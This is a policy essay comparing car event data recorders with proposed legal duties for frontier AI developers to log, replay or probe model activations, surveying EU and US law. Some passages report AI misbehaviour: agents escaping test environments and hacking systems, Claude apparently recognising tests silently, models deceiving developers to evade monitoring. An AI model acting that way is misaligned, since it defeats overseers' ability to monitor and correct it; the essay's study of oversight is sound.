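# Should Regulators Require Frontier AI Deployments to Record and Probe Internal States?

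## Vehicle recorders, model activations and the question of a legal duty

An event data recorder (EDR) in a car, usually built into the airbag controller, saves a few seconds of data from just before and during a crash. Investigators use it to work out how fast the car was going, whether the driver braked and when the airbags fired. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now run systems that write software, search the web and buy things for their users. When such a system does harm, investigators need to find out what happened and why. A law could require developers to keep records for that purpose, similar to the data an EDR saves. It could also require them to examine the numbers a model computes internally while it works. Whether the law should require either depends partly on how cars and AI models work, which is very different.

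### How a car's recorder works

The vehicle recorder developed from the airbag's control unit, which detects a crash and fires the bag. Designers later added memory to the unit so that they could study crashes and improve the airbags, according to *EDR Q&As* (2006) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The same unit still does both jobs, and in every car NHTSA knew of, switching off the recorder would probably have disabled the airbags as well. The recording lasts "seconds, not minutes", whereas an aircraft's black box records the whole journey and can include sound.

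Part 563, the US regulation that standardises these devices, distinguishes capturing data from recording them. Its text, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), defines capturing as holding readings in temporary memory that the device continuously updates, and recording as saving them in memory that survives a loss of power. On an ordinary journey the device only captures data. New speed, throttle and brake readings replace old ones in temporary memory, and none of them remain by the end of the drive.

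In a crash, the trigger for saving the temporary data is a change in the car's velocity of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or other restraint that cannot be reset, whichever comes first. Braking alone does not reach the velocity threshold, because a car slowing at 1 g, about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, loses a little over 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. Once the trigger occurs, the device copies the buffer into permanent memory. It does this on the charge in one or more capacitors because designers assume that the crash has cut off the main battery, as NHTSA explains in *Event Data Recorders* (2024), an amendment to the regulation. The device must lock the record against overwriting if an airbag fired; otherwise, a later event may replace it.

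The saved record is small and contains no audio or video. Under the older requirement, it holds speed, throttle position and brake status twice a second for the five seconds before the crash, the change in velocity during the impact a hundred times a second, whether the driver was wearing a seat belt, and when the front airbags deployed. NHTSA has since extended the pre-crash part to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, and its *Event Data Recorders* (2026) requires makers to phase in the change from September 2028. Federal law has never required ordinary cars to carry a recorder. Part 563 is an if-equipped standard, so it binds only makers that choose to install one, as nearly all now do.

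### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training and then hold them fixed while people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a more abstract representation. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer recomputes that list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

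The lists computed along the way are the model's activations, which is what "internal state" means here. The weights are the same for everyone who uses a given version of the model, but activations are specific to one text, and the hardware soon reuses the memory that held them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) points out that a model computes thousands of these lists before it produces a token, and that some of its reasoning may never appear in the text. Qwen3-235B, an open model in the paper's experiments, has 94 layers, so a conversation of a thousand tokens yields about 94,000 lists.

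Many current models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. This reasoning is output, made of tokens like the answer itself, though it is easily mistaken for a view of the model's internal state. A developer can log it as ordinary text. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats the faithfulness of written reasoning as a relation between how information moves through the internal states and how it is gradually expressed in words.

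A model's text and its activations can diverge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a method for translating activations into sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the translations contained signs of awareness that this was a test 16% of the time, although Claude's text never mentioned it. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong and sometimes include details found nowhere in the conversation. The 16% figure is therefore uncertain, but it is some evidence that a log of the text alone would omit information an investigator might want.

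A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for one property, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. It takes fewer resources to run. If the score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen, the system can refuse the request or pass it to a slower check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already uses probes against misuse in the public version of Gemini.

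### Four things a rule could demand

A rule about frontier models could ask developers for any of the following, listed roughly from the lightest burden to the heaviest.

1. Keep the text and the tool actions: what went into the model, what came out (written reasoning included), and each step taken through a tool, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.
2. Keep whatever an investigator would need to recompute the activations: the complete input, the exact version of the model and the settings under which it ran.
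3. Run probes while the model is in use and keep their scores.
4. Keep the activations themselves.

Logs of text and actions are the familiar kind of record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), named after the aviation device, proposes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. Even these logs can be hard to keep well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a company deploying a model may be unable to monitor some of the context its users supply, and that existing memory systems for agents may not support an investigation.

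Recomputing a model's activations relies on the fact that, with the weights fixed, the input determines them. Cars have no equivalent property. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) formalizes this. If *O* is everything the model received and *A* is the resulting activation, then *A* = *f*(*O*), so *A* contains no information about the outcome that is absent from *O*. The argument holds even when tokens are chosen at random, because a stored transcript includes the chosen tokens. Running that transcript through the same model again, called replay, should in principle reproduce the same internal state.

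The difficulty in reproducing a model's behaviour is having the same model and the same input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that reproduction may depend on the model version, preprocessing, inference settings, the random seed, the state of retrieved documents and tools, routing between models, and updates by the provider. A transcript removes some of these dependencies, but only if it is complete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports give the exact model and system version, and suggests that a severe incident could justify letting investigators work with the same version in the same runtime environment. If a rule required such access, developers would have to keep retired models for as long as anyone could request a replay.

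Probe scores take up almost no space. Their place on the list comes from the work behind them, since somebody has to choose the property, collect examples, train the classifier and set the threshold, and then check all of it again when the model changes. (A developer that already runs probes for its own reasons would find this demand much lighter than one starting from nothing, so the order is only rough.)

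Storing the activations avoids the need for replay. An investigator could apply a probe invented years later to the original numbers. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun place activations among the most volatile evidence an AI system produces, because the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. They consider recovery with current tools "largely aspirational" unless someone set up the capture beforehand. The developer would have to save a very large quantity of numbers as the model computed them.

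### Recording and probing are separate duties

A recording duty is a legal duty to keep specified data about a deployed model's operation, which can include text logs, materials for replay and stored activations. A probing duty requires the developer to run probes on a deployed model and to keep or act on their scores, so the developer may have to make measurements it would not otherwise have made.

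A law could require recording or probing without requiring both. It could oblige developers to keep the materials needed for replay and leave all probing to investigators after an incident. Or it could oblige them to probe every request and block those with high scores, while keeping almost no records. The two duties also carry different risks. An unnecessary record takes up storage and preserves a private conversation that someone may later open, while a false alarm from a probe can interrupt a legitimate user's task.

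US car regulation has a similar division. Part 563 covers saving and retrieving data. A separate federal safety standard covers protecting people in a frontal crash, which involves sensing the impact and firing an airbag in time. A probe that blocks a dangerous request is more like the airbag's crash sensor than the recorder. If Google or another developer began to archive the scores from its misuse probes, the archive would be a by-product of a safety device, as the car recorder was at first.

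### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Serious incidents are rare beside the volume of ordinary use, on the road and in AI services alike, and that makes it attractive to discard nearly everything and save only what surrounds an incident. The maker also controls the device. Car makers decide where the recorder sits and must see to it that a tool for reading it is on sale; AI developers usually hold the weights and decide what their systems log. (Models with openly published weights are an exception, since anyone can download one and run it beyond the developer's reach.)

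Disputes over fault are also similar for AI and cars. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI agent. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the agent's document store, malicious instructions hidden in its input, an update to the model or weak controls on the transaction tool. The firm has its logs, but only the provider can inspect the model. An outside regulator starts with little more than the harmful outputs, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model. After a car crash, the driver, maker and insurer may disagree just as sharply. But the recorder is in the wreck, and NHTSA regards the vehicle's owner as the owner of the data, whereas an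 AI provider keeps the evidence about its model.

The invented case also shows a weakness in the analogy. A crash triggers a vehicle's recorder within a fraction of a second, but the agent's harm builds up over weeks, with no single event comparable to a jolt of 8 km/h. By the time a client complained, the servers would have overwritten any short buffer of activations many times. Lawmakers would have to define a different trigger, perhaps a complaint, a blocked tool action or a high probe score. If they chose the probe score, the duty to record would depend on the duty to probe, because the developer could not know what to save without running the probe.

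A speed reading also has a known unit, and Part 563 requires it to be accurate to within 1 km/h, which an engineer can check on a test track. Probe scores have no common unit, and a score of 0.9 from one developer's probe need not mean the same as 0.9 from another's, because each depends on the examples used in training. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by weighing false alarms against missed attacks, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests. That is reasonable for a product with many ordinary users, but a regulator might weigh the errors differently and choose another threshold for the same scores. Gao argues that a score can be used as an alarm only after someone has decided whether to count alarms per request or per task, and has calibrated the threshold for the particular deployment.

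The records also differ in what they contain. A car recorder saves some information about the safety system itself, such as the status of the airbag warning lamp and deployment times, but most of its data describe behaviour, including speed, pedal use and seat belt use. The nearest AI equivalent is a log of text and tool actions, the lightest of the four demands. Investigators cannot rerun a crash to recover readings that the device failed to save, but a developer with the full transcript and the old weights can run the model again. How much that reduces the need to store activations depends on how closely a replay matches the original run in practice.

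## What AI law already requires and what has been proposed

Frontier developers already have to report serious incidents, and some companies will soon have to keep logs. But no statute in the European Union or the United States appears to require developers to store a model's activations or to run probes on it. A European code of practice comes closest, because it gives activations as an example of what outside evaluators may need to see. Three bills in Congress would have evaluators or auditors examine frontier models, but their published summaries mention neither activations nor probes.

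### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system could become dangerous or change substantially, and help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. The article states these purposes but not which data to record, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, likewise concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on this.

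The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. This is the closest the Act comes to Part 563's list of data elements, since an inspector could check a log for missing items. All four items describe events around the model rather than its internal state. A company may choose to log activations as well. A tamper-evident log like the one *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes would also go beyond Article 12, which has no rule about altering a log after the fact.

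Providers must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, under the retention rule reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems, according to *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a guide by the software vendor FireTail. FireTail also argues that scheduled exports, or logs that a person has to start, would not count as automatic.

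Article 19 requires providers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", which is a major limitation for frontier models. If a recruitment company builds a CV-screening tool on another developer's model, the company is the provider of the high-risk system and holds the tool's inputs and outputs. But the activations exist only on the model developer's servers, so the company cannot keep them, and Article 19 does not clearly require the developer to keep them either.

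None of this applies yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards, many of which are unfinished. (ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been working on one for AI system logging, numbered 24970.)

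Even after those dates, the duty will depend on how someone uses a model, because a frontier model is not a high-risk system in itself. Article 12 would probably not cover the agent in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, which steered a firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing, but not investment advice. Article 12 would probably not cover a general coding assistant either.

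### Incident files and evaluators' access under the EU code

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models and has applied to new ones since August 2025. The European Commission's powers to request information and demand access to a model began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks companies have a strong incentive to sign the code, since regulators will assume that those that adhere to it also comply with the Act.

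For the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out an incident file that includes the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and a root-cause analysis. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The root-cause analysis can follow the first report, but the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

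The root-cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used" and any failure of the safeguards. Under the code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum list, so the factors could extend to internal state. But a developer could still complete the whole file from text logs. If it lacks some of the information, it only has to say so in the file.

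The five-year rule also applies only to information that a developer has gathered about an incident. By itself, it does not require anyone to keep conversations in case one later matters. None of these incident provisions guarantees a running record like the buffer in a car's recorder.

Parts of the code would help with replay, though that is not their purpose. In the code, "model" means the relevant version, so an incident file should identify the version at fault, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends. Model evaluations under the code should also be reproducible from the same data, software code and conditions, but this applies only to tests, not to the customer's conversation that preceded an incident. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years after it goes on the market. This requirement does not cover the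 weights, so an investigator in the fourth year might have a thorough description of a model that nobody can still run.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's appendix on evaluators requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, unless the signatories have already shown it to be comparably safe or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, chains of thought, gradients (which show how the output would shift if the weights or the input changed slightly) and logits (the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities).

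This is an acknowledgement that outputs may not be enough to judge a model by, but it concerns tests of the model and creates no record of how the model behaved with the public. It is also vague. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. They report that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

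The code deals less well with written reasoning. Its glossary lists reasoning traces that are representative of the model's "inner workings" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound. But Baherwani and colleagues point out that some reasoning may never appear in the text. A developer would therefore need independent evidence about the activations to establish that a trace is representative, and the glossary gives no method for getting it.

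### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

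The Commission's reported questions are about containment, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it has asked for activations or probe scores. The agents escaped during testing, before any customer was involved, so a recording duty that began at public release would not have covered the events that most alarmed regulators. Lawmakers drafting such a duty would have to decide whether a developer's own use of a model counts as deployment.

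### State laws in the United States

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and foreign rules are converging on a requirement that developers write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, centers on this requirement. As enacted, it also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This short incident report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

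SB 53 has an even narrower retention rule, which requires a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the full text for five years. The statute doesn't mention activations or probes, and it doesn't set a retention period for logs of ordinary use.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to examine internal states. The incidents they must report include a model deceiving them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. If the model's text looked innocent, developers might have trouble detecting the deception without examining activations. But SB 53 requires developers to report only what they have discovered, so a company that doesn't examine activations may have less to report.

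California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company whose framework commits it to running probes must run them. This resembles an if-equipped standard, but Part 563 specifies what an installed recorder must save and how accurately, whereas SB 53 lets a company write its own commitment and change it by publishing the new version with a justification.

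New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could examine a developer's probes if the developer runs any, but an annual audit is a poor substitute for records of individual conversations.

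### Three bills in Congress

None of the federal proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would have independent verification organisations do the testing. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act already included independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

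The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. This requirement would cover the kind of testing incident the Commission has been asking about only if the company had already counted the test as a deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but say its biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

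*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency. In it, Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text. They could add requirements about internal states at that stage, or the regulator could add them later through the standards it writes.

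An evaluator working inside the company would be well placed to examine activations if the law gave them that level of access. Such a law would create a duty to grant access, separate from any duty to record or probe. The evaluator could run probes on test prompts without the developer having to probe its customers' requests. After an incident, the evaluator could replay the conversation only if the developer had kept it.

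Other proposals also emphasise people and institutions over data. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), favoured putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked the Senate in a joint letter for mandatory, independent audits, but did not specify what the auditors should be able to see. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

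A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal calls for proposals on "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and computing resources, rather than models' internal states, according to the text at congress.wiki.

Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor for state law, so states could add their own recording duty. A rival federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would make that harder. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Courts would probably have to decide whether a rule about logs from deployed models counts as regulating development.

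### The argument that outputs are not enough

The best-known argument for access to internals is *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a model that behaves well on those may fail on others. It is also hard to tell from a bad output what caused it.

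White-box access means access to the weights, activations and gradients. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and can fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous capability is gone or merely suppressed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Anthropic has found evidence, though uncertain, that Claude recognises tests without saying so. This somewhat strengthens the central premise, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. The premise that outsiders have no claim to see internals is weaker on paper now that the EU code names activations, but Charnock and colleagues' 2026 findings suggest that much of the original complaint still holds in practice.

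The main objection is security. Frontier models' weights are very valuable, and letting more people inspect them gives thieves more chances to steal them. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how adversaries could exploit outside access and compares the risks of different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues had already anticipated the concern and discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards. The disagreement now seems to be mostly about which safeguards are good enough for each kind of access.

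This argument supports white-box access more strongly than it supports a mandate to record internal states. Casper and colleagues were writing about auditors who examine a model, and an auditor with the weights can compute activations whenever they are needed. Gao's result that activations contain nothing about the outcome beyond what is in the complete input is compatible with the case for white-box access, because computing activations from the input requires the weights. If replay is accurate enough, the argument supports giving investigators the old model and the full transcript, but it gives much less support to storing activations and almost none to making developers run probes on every request.

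### Amodei's objection to a mandate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advocates interpretability research, the study of models' internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared its goal to an MRI scan for AI. But he opposed making companies perform such scans at that stage, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred that governments make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

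Amodei's objection is weaker than it was for misuse. A legislator could cite Google's misuse probes in Gemini and require other developers to run similar probes and keep the scores, but would still have to set an acceptable error rate. The objection still largely holds for hidden goals or deception, because a legal duty to detect deception in activations would require developers to use methods whose reliability is disputed.

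At least part of his alternative has also become law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois will soon require the same. The coalition that wrote to the Senate had argued that voluntary commitments to this kind of transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding standards.

Anthropic now asks for more than disclosure. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically assess developers and their models, and report any imminent risk of certain catastrophes within 72 hours of an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak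 AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluation in principle, but the reported terms include no duty to record activations or run probes.

Amodei's objection to a probing duty applies less strongly to a recording duty. A law could require developers to keep the materials for replay for a fixed period, and engineers would know what that meant without any advance in interpretability. Developers might still object to the cost, or to keeping so many private conversations.

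## What vehicle recorders must capture

In 2006, the US regulator NHTSA based its requirements for car crash records largely on the data manufacturers were already saving. It specified a minimum set of readings and a format for any others that manufacturers chose to add, but decided against requiring a recorder in every car. It has since lengthened the required recording time and corrected several technical requirements. The EU and China do require recorders.

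### From makers' own devices to a common format

General Motors fitted the first commercial recorders to selected models in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Black Boxes" in Passenger Vehicles* (2014). The recorders were used mainly to control airbags and record their deployment. NHTSA's crash investigators first used such data in 1991, with GM's help. In 1997 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, recommended that NHTSA and the car industry gather more of this data. A working group that NHTSA set up reported in 2001 that most systems were proprietary, so only the car's maker could download and analyse the record.

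Petitioners asked NHTSA three times to make recorders compulsory. It refused twice in the late 1990s, partly because manufacturers were already moving towards installing them. A third petition, from Ricardo Martinez in 2001, also asked for standardised data. NHTSA granted only that request, which led to Part 563.

When NHTSA issued the rule in August 2006, it estimated that 64% of new light vehicles already had a recorder. It saw no need for a mandate but said it would reconsider if the trend toward installing recorders slowed or reversed. An if-equipped standard, which applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, limits how much the regulator can ask for, because a maker that finds the requirements too expensive can leave the device out. NHTSA itself wrote that a long list of non-essential elements could raise costs and jeopardise the high rate of installation.

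### The minimum set of 2006

NHTSA's 2004 draft listed 18 required data elements and 24 conditional ones. The final rule listed 15 and 30. Every recorder must save the 15 required elements, but the rule applies to most of the other 30 only "if recorded". For example, a maker does not have to save sideways acceleration, but if it does, it must use the standard format and sampling rate.

Two of the 30 requirements are stricter. If a car has front airbags that inflate in stages, its recorder must save the timing of each stage, even if the maker's earlier devices did not. NHTSA wanted those times because they help show whether the crash sensors worked properly. Both requirements depend on which airbags the car has, so a maker that uses simpler ones has nothing to add.

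The recorded data must also survive a crash. NHTSA requires it to be readable ten days after the frontal and side crash tests that carmakers already had to run. Throttle position, brake status and engine speed are exempt because test cars hit the barrier with the engine off. No official test therefore shows that the recorder would preserve throttle position and brake status, two of the three readings it must take repeatedly before a crash, although nothing suggests that they are more fragile than the rest.

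NHTSA first proposed eight seconds of pre-crash data. After comments on the draft, it settled on five seconds, at two samples a second. It reasoned that five seconds would be enough to reconstruct a crash, while a longer recording might overload the microprocessor and lose all the data.

The accuracy requirements needed more correction. The original rule required acceleration data, if a maker recorded it, to be sampled 500 times a second, accurate to within 5% and reported in steps of 0.01 g. In 2008 NHTSA relaxed these to 100 samples a second, 10% and 0.5 g. Manufacturers objected again, because deceleration in a severe crash can briefly exceed the sensor's range. The reading then stays at the sensor's maximum, which is called clipping. GM showed NHTSA data in which the error exceeded 10% at some moments. Manufacturers said that to meet the limit they would need sensors with a much wider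 range, which are less sensitive and could make the airbags work less well.

In its 2011 response, NHTSA refused to drop acceleration from the rule, since investigators use it to judge how airbags and seat belts performed. It agreed that it should not require more accuracy than sensors chosen for a safety role could deliver. It also added a requirement to Part 563 to flag clipped data, so that readers can tell a true peak from a reading cut off at the sensor's limit. NHTSA moved the compliance date from September 2010 to September 2012, partly because of such revisions and partly to let manufacturers fit the changes into their normal product cycles.

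### Three attempts at a mandate

The first serious push in Congress to require recorders followed Toyota's recalls over unintended acceleration. In April 2010 a House committee investigating the recalls released a draft bill that would have required them in all new vehicles, as Automotive Fleet's *Proposed Draft of Auto Bill Draft Would Require 'Black Boxes'* (2010) reported. The committee's later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 2010* (2010), applied the requirement to each maker's entire fleet from model year 2015.

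That bill would also have required the regulator to set recording times long enough to capture all the relevant data from a crash, including a rollover. It would have allowed a new trigger for events such as full braking that lasts more than ten seconds, even if the car hits nothing. Such a trigger could have recorded a runaway car whose driver eventually stopped it. The bill would have barred any requirement to record the vehicle's location, except for emergency response.

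Committees in both chambers reported versions of the bill that year (GovInfo index entry, *Motor Vehicle Safety Act*), but neither became law. A separate Senate bill would have given manufacturers three years to put recorders in light vehicles and seven years for heavier ones (Senator Tom Udall, *Udall Introduces VEHICLE Safety Legislation*, 2010). It died after a committee hearing. In 2012 the Senate passed a mandate as part of a transport bill, but Congress left it out of the final law because some members worried about drivers' privacy.

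NHTSA then tried to require recorders by regulation. Its proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2012), estimated that about 92% of model year 2010 light vehicles had some kind of recorder and that the remaining 8% would not get one without a rule. The vehicles without recorders were disproportionately expensive models, which were more likely to have the newest collision-avoidance systems. NHTSA wanted early evidence of how those systems performed in real crashes. Moving the requirement into a federal safety standard would also have let NHTSA seek civil penalties from manufacturers that omitted the recorder or installed one that did not work properly. The proposal did not change the list of data elements.

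The House of Representatives voted more than once to bar federal spending on a mandate. NHTSA received over 1,000 comments. Most raised privacy concerns, and many came from people who wrongly believed the recorder would continuously log their location or driving.

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019), NHTSA gave a different reason for withdrawing the proposal. By its count, 99.6% of new light vehicles in model year 2017 had a recorder that met Part 563, so it judged that a mandate was no longer worth its limited resources. Its later estimate for model year 2021 was 99.5%. The earlier 92% figure is not quite comparable because it included devices that might not have met the standard, but the prediction that the remaining 8% of vehicles would go without recorders was still wrong.

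Jason Levine, who headed the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, criticised the withdrawal, arguing that investigators' need for uniform crash data grows with each new generation of safety technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Agency Pulls Obama Proposal to Require Event Data Recorders in Cars* (2019). His argument supports updating the list of data elements better than it supports the mandate NHTSA had dropped, which would have applied the 2006 list to the few cars still without recorders.

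### The study behind the 20-second window

In the FAST Act of December 2015, Congress told NHTSA to study how many seconds of data investigators need to find the cause of a crash, and then to regulate accordingly. NHTSA hired researchers at Virginia Tech, who did the study in two phases. NHTSA's proposal in the Federal Register (2022) gives the details.

The first phase measured how often five seconds was too short. The researchers took recorder data from 1,583 crashes between 2000 and 2015, of which 329 were rear-end crashes, 839 happened at intersections and 415 involved a car leaving the road. For each crash, they looked for when the driver released the accelerator, began to brake or began to steer away. If the driver had already begun one of these actions when the recording started, the recorder had missed its beginning.

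The first phase could not show how much longer the recording should be, because most of the devices had saved only five seconds. For the second phase, the researchers used recordings from two earlier projects in which volunteers made ordinary journeys in cars fitted with cameras and instruments. They timed comparable events: braking behind another car, driving up to and through an intersection, and drifting out of a lane and back. Few of these events ended in a crash, so the researchers used near misses and normal manoeuvres as stand-ins for crashes.

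| | Rear-end | Intersection | Road departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of steering missed by a 5-second record | 80% | 64% | 88% |
| Start of braking missed | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Release of accelerator missed | 9% | 4–5% | 8% |
| Median length of comparable event | 4.5 s | 12.6–15.1 s | 3.2 s |
| Length that covers 90% of comparable events | 12.3 s | 16.0–18.6 s | 6.0 s |

The ranges for intersections cover two-lane to seven-lane roads. NHTSA chose 20 seconds because it covers the 90th percentile for all three crash types. Without intersection crashes, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. An intersection crash often begins with a mistake on the approach, such as rolling through a stop sign, so the recording has to start before the car reaches the intersection.

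Engineers and manufacturers criticised the study when NHTSA consulted on the change. SAE International, an engineering standards body, said the study measured drivers' behaviour instead of the causes of crashes, and that the extra seconds would almost always show a car in steady motion. GM already saved eight seconds and considered that more than enough. NHTSA replied that driver error contributes to most crashes, so investigators need to see what the driver did to find the cause.

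The steering figures are the weakest part of the study. Few of the older recorders saved steering, and some registered only movements of more than 16 degrees. The researchers also counted any non-zero steering angle at the five-second mark as a manoeuvre already in progress, which might have inflated the figure by including drivers who were following a bend. The coarse sensors could have lowered it by missing some early steering. The braking result is more reliable, though a foot resting on the pedal would have counted as braking.

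Some recorders in the sample held eight seconds of data, which the researchers cut to five for consistency. SAE also pointed out that the researchers had not reconstructed those crashes both with and without the extra three seconds to check whether the conclusions changed. The study shows that short recordings often miss the driver's first reaction, but it didn't measure how often a longer recording would lead investigators to a different cause.

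Twenty seconds does not cover every case either. In 14 road-departure crashes involving the instrumented cars, the median driver had released the accelerator 23 seconds before leaving the road. Fourteen crashes are too few to set a standard by, but the 90th percentile came mostly from driving that ended safely and may not hold for crashes.

### From 11 samples to 201

NHTSA also raised the sampling rate, from two samples a second to ten. At two samples a second, the recorder can miss a driver pressing and releasing the brake between readings. Readings from different sensors are also not exactly synchronised, which makes it hard to tell whether the car responded to the driver or acted first. The higher rate reduces both problems.

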